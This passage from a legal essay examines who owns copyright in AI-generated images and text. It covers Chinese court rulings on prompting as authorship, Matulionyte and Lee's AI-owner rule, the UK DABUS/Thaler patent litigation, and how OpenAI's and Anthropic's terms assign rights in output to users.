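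Later Chinese courts have still been willing to protect AI images but have asked claimants for better evidence. In a case publicised in 2025, a court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped balloon whose creator had revised the prompts in Midjourney and then edited the image in Photoshop. The protection did not stop others from building a real balloon based on the same idea. A court in nearby Zhangjiagang refused to protect images of a butterfly-shaped children's chair. The designer could not regenerate the images or produce the original records of how they were made, and the prompts had not determined enough of the images' expression.

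The Beijing Internet Court also became stricter. In a 2025 case about a picture of a cat-themed pendant, it required the claimant to prove what creative choices went into the image, and did not accept a reconstruction made afterwards. Chinese courts are not formally bound by each other's decisions on such questions, so these rulings do not set a fixed rule. But they suggest that users who want copyright should save their prompts, settings and drafts.

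Matulionyte and Lee wrote before *Li v Liu*, and their criticism of *Feilin* does not show that they would reject the later decision. They accept that some users contribute significantly to AI output but do not say how many prompts or what kind of choices would be enough. In April 2025, the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao interviewed Lee about Studio Ghibli-style images made with ChatGPT, according to CUHK Law's notice *Prof. Jyh-An LEE was interviewed by Ming Pao regarding copyright issues* (2025). The notice does not include his view on whether prompting can be authorship.

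### One image under both approaches

Suppose a designer wants a poster of a lighthouse. She enters forty prompts, changing the viewpoint, weather and colours, and chooses one of the results. She then repaints the sky in Photoshop and adds a fishing boat she drew herself. A rival company later uses the poster without permission.

In the US, the Copyright Office would probably register her boat and, if creative enough, her new sky. She would have to disclaim the AI-generated lighthouse, however carefully she had worded her prompts. If the rival copied the whole poster, she could sue over the parts she had made. If it cropped out the boat and replaced the sky, only machine-made expression would remain, and under the Office's view she would probably have no claim. A ruling for Allen could improve her position if the court accepted that prompts can make a user the author of an image.

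Under the approach in *Li v Liu*, a Chinese court could treat the forty prompts as part of her creative work and protect the lighthouse too, which would let her object even to the cropped version. She would need to show how her choices shaped the picture, ideally with the original prompts, settings and intermediate images. If she had kept only the Photoshop file, she could still prove that she painted the sky and drew the boat, but she might fail to prove any authorship of the lighthouse, which would leave her in much the same position as in the US.

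## Who should own the copyright in AI output?

If the law protects AI output that no human wrote, such as a market report, Matulionyte and Lee propose that the AI system's owner should hold the copyright unless a contract provides otherwise. They draw this rule from a 2020 High Court judgment on patents, but the judgment does not support it. The rule therefore depends on their economic arguments, and AI companies' own contracts now cast doubt on some of those arguments.

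### From the developer and the user to the owner

Matulionyte and Lee begin by ruling out the AI system itself as the owner. It cannot hold rights because it has no legal personality, and they note that no court had ever granted ownership to an AI system.

They then reject the developer and the user as general answers, because many developers have little control over the output and some users, like the law firm in *Feilin*, contribute almost nothing. A rule that favoured the largest contributor would avoid this problem, but courts would have to compare contributions in every case.

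The owner of an AI system can be a different party from its developer and its users. A software company might develop a music generator and sell it to a record label, which lets songwriters use it for a fee. The software company is then the developer, the label is the owner and the songwriters are the users. Tencent was the developer, owner and user of Dreamwriter, so it would have owned the copyright in the report under any of these rules.

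Matulionyte and Lee look to patent law for a solution because it resembles copyright law. Both reward creation in order to encourage it, and both normally give the first right to the creator, with an exception for employers. The US Supreme Court has also borrowed from patent law in copyright cases, including *Sony v Universal* (1984), on video recorders, and *Grokster* (2005), on file-sharing software. But those cases concerned when a company is liable for its customers' copying, so they only weakly support borrowing a rule about ownership.

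### The DABUS case and the fruit tree

Stephen Thaler, who failed to register the Creativity Machine's picture in the US, also owned an AI system called DABUS. In 2018 he applied for UK patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He said DABUS had devised both, and he claimed the patents as its owner. The UK Intellectual Property Office refused to proceed with the applications, and the High Court dismissed his appeal in September 2020.

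In his judgment, Mr Justice Marcus Smith mentioned a general rule that the owner of a thing owns its fruits. Matulionyte and Lee apply this rule to software. If you buy an orchard, you own next year's apples even if somebody else planted the trees, and the owner of an AI system should likewise own the articles it produces.

Matulionyte and Lee read the judgment as suggesting that the owner of an AI system should own its inventions, and at one point they write that the court "concluded" this, but it did not. NIPC Law's *Thaler v The Comptroller* (2020) reports that the judge, Smith, called Thaler's claim hopeless because DABUS was a thing and could neither hold an invention nor transfer one to him. The Court of Appeal explained in *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021) that Smith accepted that the owner of a thing such as a tree owns its fruit, but found no such rule for patents. In a passage that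 Matulionyte and Lee themselves quote, Smith considers what would follow if ownership were enough, "contrary to my conclusion".

Smith did leave open a different argument, that the owner or controller of an AI system could be the inventor, which the Patents Act defines as the "actual deviser" of the invention. Nobody made that argument because Thaler had insisted that he was not the inventor. Smith did not regard it as improper, according to a passage quoted in Slaughter and May's *AI and the fight for inventorship*, but he did not decide whether it would succeed. Matulionyte and Lee are closer to the judgment when they write that an owner can "possibly" claim a patent. Even if the argument succeeded, it would make Thaler an inventor, whereas the AI-owner rule would give him the output without treating him as its creator.

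### What the higher courts decided

The Court of Appeal dismissed Thaler's next appeal in September 2021, five months before the article appeared. Matulionyte and Lee mention this in a footnote and say the court did not specifically address whether Thaler could be both inventor and owner. But the majority rejected the broader idea behind their rule, with Lord Justice Arnold finding no rule of law that an intangible thing belongs to whoever owns the physical property that produced it.

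Arnold's reasoning also weakens the comparison with a tree. Someone who has exclusive possession of a tree can generally keep its apples from others too. But any number of people can use an invention or a text at once, and possessing the machine that produced it does not stop them. Arnold gave the example of a photograph taken with someone else's camera. The camera's owner does not own the copyright, though the photographer may.

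He added that under the Copyright Act 1956 the owner of the film had owned the copyright in a photograph. That rule was quite like the one Matulionyte and Lee want for AI, and Parliament dropped it in the 1988 Act. A legislature could adopt a similar rule for AI, but a court could not derive one from an analogy with fruit trees.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Thaler's final appeal in December 2023, in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*. Lord Kitchin, who had decided *Nova* as a High Court judge, wrote the judgment. Thaler's lawyers had argued that he owned DABUS's inventions just as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. Kitchin replied that this doctrine applies to physical property and that there was "no principled basis" for extending it to inventions. The Patents Act gave Thaler no right to a patent merely because he owned the machine.

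The ruling interprets the Patents Act, so it does not bind a court in a copyright case. The UK Supreme Court said it was not deciding whether AI-generated inventions should be patentable as a matter of policy. It added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a tool. He later tried to make that claim, but the High Court refused to let him change his account, as IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) reports.

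In the US, Thaler argued that he owned the copyright in the Creativity Machine's picture under the work-made-for-hire doctrine, which treats an employer as the author of an employee's work. The district court rejected this too, according to Stanford's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The AI-owner rule would therefore almost certainly need legislation.

### The four advantages

Matulionyte and Lee think their rule would be more certain than one based on contributions. A court would only have to find out who owned the program, rather than decide whether the programmer, the data supplier or the user had done most to produce a market report. They set aside disputes about who owns the program.

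They also argue that the rule would leave no gap, because an AI system nearly always has an owner. If copyright depended on someone's contribution instead, the report would fall into the public domain when nobody had contributed enough. Avoiding that is an advantage only if the report deserves protection, which their article assumes.

A third advantage is that fewer works would have several owners. Suppose a musician makes a song with Magenta, Google's AI music system, and the law recognises both the musician and Google as contributors. Each might need the other's permission to license the song, and they may never have dealt with each other. Under the AI-owner rule, Google would own the song alone. If several companies had built an AI system together, they would share the copyright, but they would already have a working relationship.

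Matulionyte and Lee accept that this would not always work. One company's program might write a text and another's might edit it, which would make strangers co-owners. They say it remains to be seen how often this would happen. A newspaper that drafts with one company's model and edits with another's would have this problem.

Finally, Matulionyte and Lee argue that owners of AI systems would be more willing to let others use them if the owners had the rights to the output. IBM built Watson to compete on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and later let other companies use it for services such as financial planning and cancer treatment plans. Matulionyte and Lee suggest that IBM would not have done so if it could not claim what Watson produced. They take the example from Ryan Abbott, a law professor who represented Thaler in the DABUS litigation. IBM has supported such a rule for patents, but its support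 is not strong evidence because it would benefit from the rule.

### Can investment justify ownership?

The AI-owner rule can give copyright to someone who has created nothing. If Thaler sold DABUS, the buyer would own whatever it produced next. Matulionyte and Lee think this is reasonable, arguing that ownership depends on investment and does not require a substantial contribution. They compare the buyer to an employer, who owns what employees create, and to someone who buys an existing copyright.

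These comparisons only partly fit, because an employer or a buyer takes over a right that arose from a human author's work, and an AI-generated report never had a human author. The right in a sound recording is a better comparison because it rewards investment. But a record producer pays for a particular recording, while the owner of a general-purpose AI system pays for the system and may never hear the song that a user makes with it. A musician who pays for a subscription and spends a week on the song may have invested more in it than the owner has.

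The UK's necessary-arrangements test raises a further difficulty, because paying for something is not obviously the same as arranging it. A finance company might buy an AI system and lease it to a newspaper, which installs it, chooses the data and schedules the reports. The newspaper seems to have made all the arrangements for the reports, even though the finance company paid for the system.

Matulionyte and Lee could reply that they want to replace the necessary-arrangements test, so their rule does not have to fit its wording. They could also point to the Act's similar wording for film and record producers, whose arrangements often include raising money. And besides paying for AI systems, most owners train, host and maintain them. This is a good answer for a company like OpenAI, but the finance company would still need a new law. The UK government now proposes to repeal section 9(3), so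 Parliament seems unlikely to pass one.

### When someone else uses the system

Matulionyte and Lee recognise that their rule can seem unreasonable when the owner licenses the system to someone who needs the output. In their example, an IT company licenses an article-writing system to a media company, which expects to own the articles or at least to have exclusive use of them. If the IT company owned the articles and could offer them to a rival, the media company might not want the system.

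This situation would be common because software companies usually license their products rather than sell them, as Matulionyte and Lee note. The developer of an AI system would therefore normally remain its owner. Their rule would often give the developer the copyright, even though they had found the developer's claim too weak when it was based on creative contribution.

The media company can negotiate, but a musician who uses Magenta usually has to accept Google's standard terms, especially if access is free. She might spend days getting a song she likes and then find that she doesn't own it. Matulionyte and Lee concede that the rule does not seem ideal for users like her.

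One possible solution is to require the system's owner to control it as well. Smith may have hinted at this in his judgment, because he assumed that Thaler was the only person who owned and operated DABUS. Matulionyte and Lee reject the requirement. Once the IT company has licensed its system, the media company controls a system that the IT company still owns. Neither company would meet both conditions, so nobody would own the articles.

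This is a convincing objection to a rule that requires both. But a legislature could instead give the copyright to whoever controls the system, which would be the media company in this example. Matulionyte and Lee do not discuss that option. It would fill the gap, though it would create some uncertainty about chatbots, which run on the provider's servers but respond to the user's prompts.

They rely on contracts and competition instead. Because the AI-owner rule is only a default, the media company could pay a higher fee to own its articles. An IT company that did not want the copyright, or the responsibilities that might come with it, could assign it. If an owner offered poor terms, users could move to a competitor.

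Competition could help the musician even though she cannot negotiate, because a provider that improves its standard terms to attract better-informed customers improves them for her too. It would help less if she skipped the terms and discovered the problem only when her song became a hit. She could use a different system for her next song, but Google would still own the first one.

### What AI companies' terms say

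OpenAI and Anthropic now assign any rights they have in output to their users. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to consumers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, provide that the user owns the output as far as the law allows, and assign to the user any rights OpenAI has in it. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do the same for business customers. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company assigns its rights to individual users who comply with the terms. A musician who asks ChatGPT for lyrics therefore gets whatever copyright OpenAI might have had, without negotiating.

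OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their systems while giving up ownership of the output. This supports the prediction that contracts can protect users, including those with no bargaining power, but it counts against the claim that companies need to own the output before they will give others access.

The evidence is not conclusive, because both companies assign their rights only "if any" exist. In many countries they are probably giving away very little. If the law clearly gave them a valuable copyright in every song and article their systems produced, they might keep it or charge for it.

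Matulionyte and Lee want a default that suits most parties, so that few have to negotiate a different one. If providers usually pass their rights to users, a rule that gave users the copyright from the start would reach the same result more directly. This would save little effort, since a provider only has to put one clause in its standard terms. The default matters more when that clause does not apply. Anthropic assigns its rights subject to the user's compliance with its terms, so a user who broke them might not receive the copyright. Anthropic would then own the output under the AI-owner rule, but the user would own it under a user rule.

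The companies still restrict some uses of their systems and output by contract. OpenAI forbids users from using its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids customers from using its services to train them. But if the musician posts her lyrics online and a rival AI company copies them, the rival has not broken any contract with OpenAI. OpenAI might have been able to object if it owned a copyright in the lyrics, but it has assigned any copyright to the musician.

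### Who owns an open or fine-tuned model?

The AI-owner rule is harder to apply when a company releases a model with open weights, because it is much less clear who owns the system. The company publishes the numbers that the model learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Suppose the musician runs such a model on her own computer. The developer may have intellectual property rights in the model, but the musician owns the computer and has her own copy of the file.

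Comparing the AI to a fruit tree seems to favour the musician, because the owner of an apple tree owns its apples even if somebody else bred the variety. Comparing it to licensed software favours the developer. A developer that owns the AI acquires copyright in songs it will never hear, and the musician needs a licence that assigns the copyright to her. If the musician owns the AI, the AI-owner rule gives the copyright to users of open models but to providers of hosted ones.

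Some companies also host models that others developed. Cerebras, a chip company, claims no ownership of output and leaves the question to the model developer's terms, according to a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Terms of Use (ROW)*. Its customers may therefore have to read two contracts to find out who owns an article.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, makes ownership even harder to decide. If a London newspaper fine-tunes a developer's model on its own archive, the newspaper and the developer have both helped to make the resulting system. If they don't agree in advance who owns it, a court might treat them as co-owners or compare their contributions. Matulionyte and Lee proposed their rule largely to avoid both outcomes.

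A statute could define the owner as whoever runs the model and decides who may use it. The musician and the newspaper would then own what they produced on their own computers, while OpenAI would own ChatGPT's output until it assigned the copyright to the user. This definition would settle most of these cases, but it would make ownership depend on control, which Matulionyte and Lee wanted to exclude from the rule.
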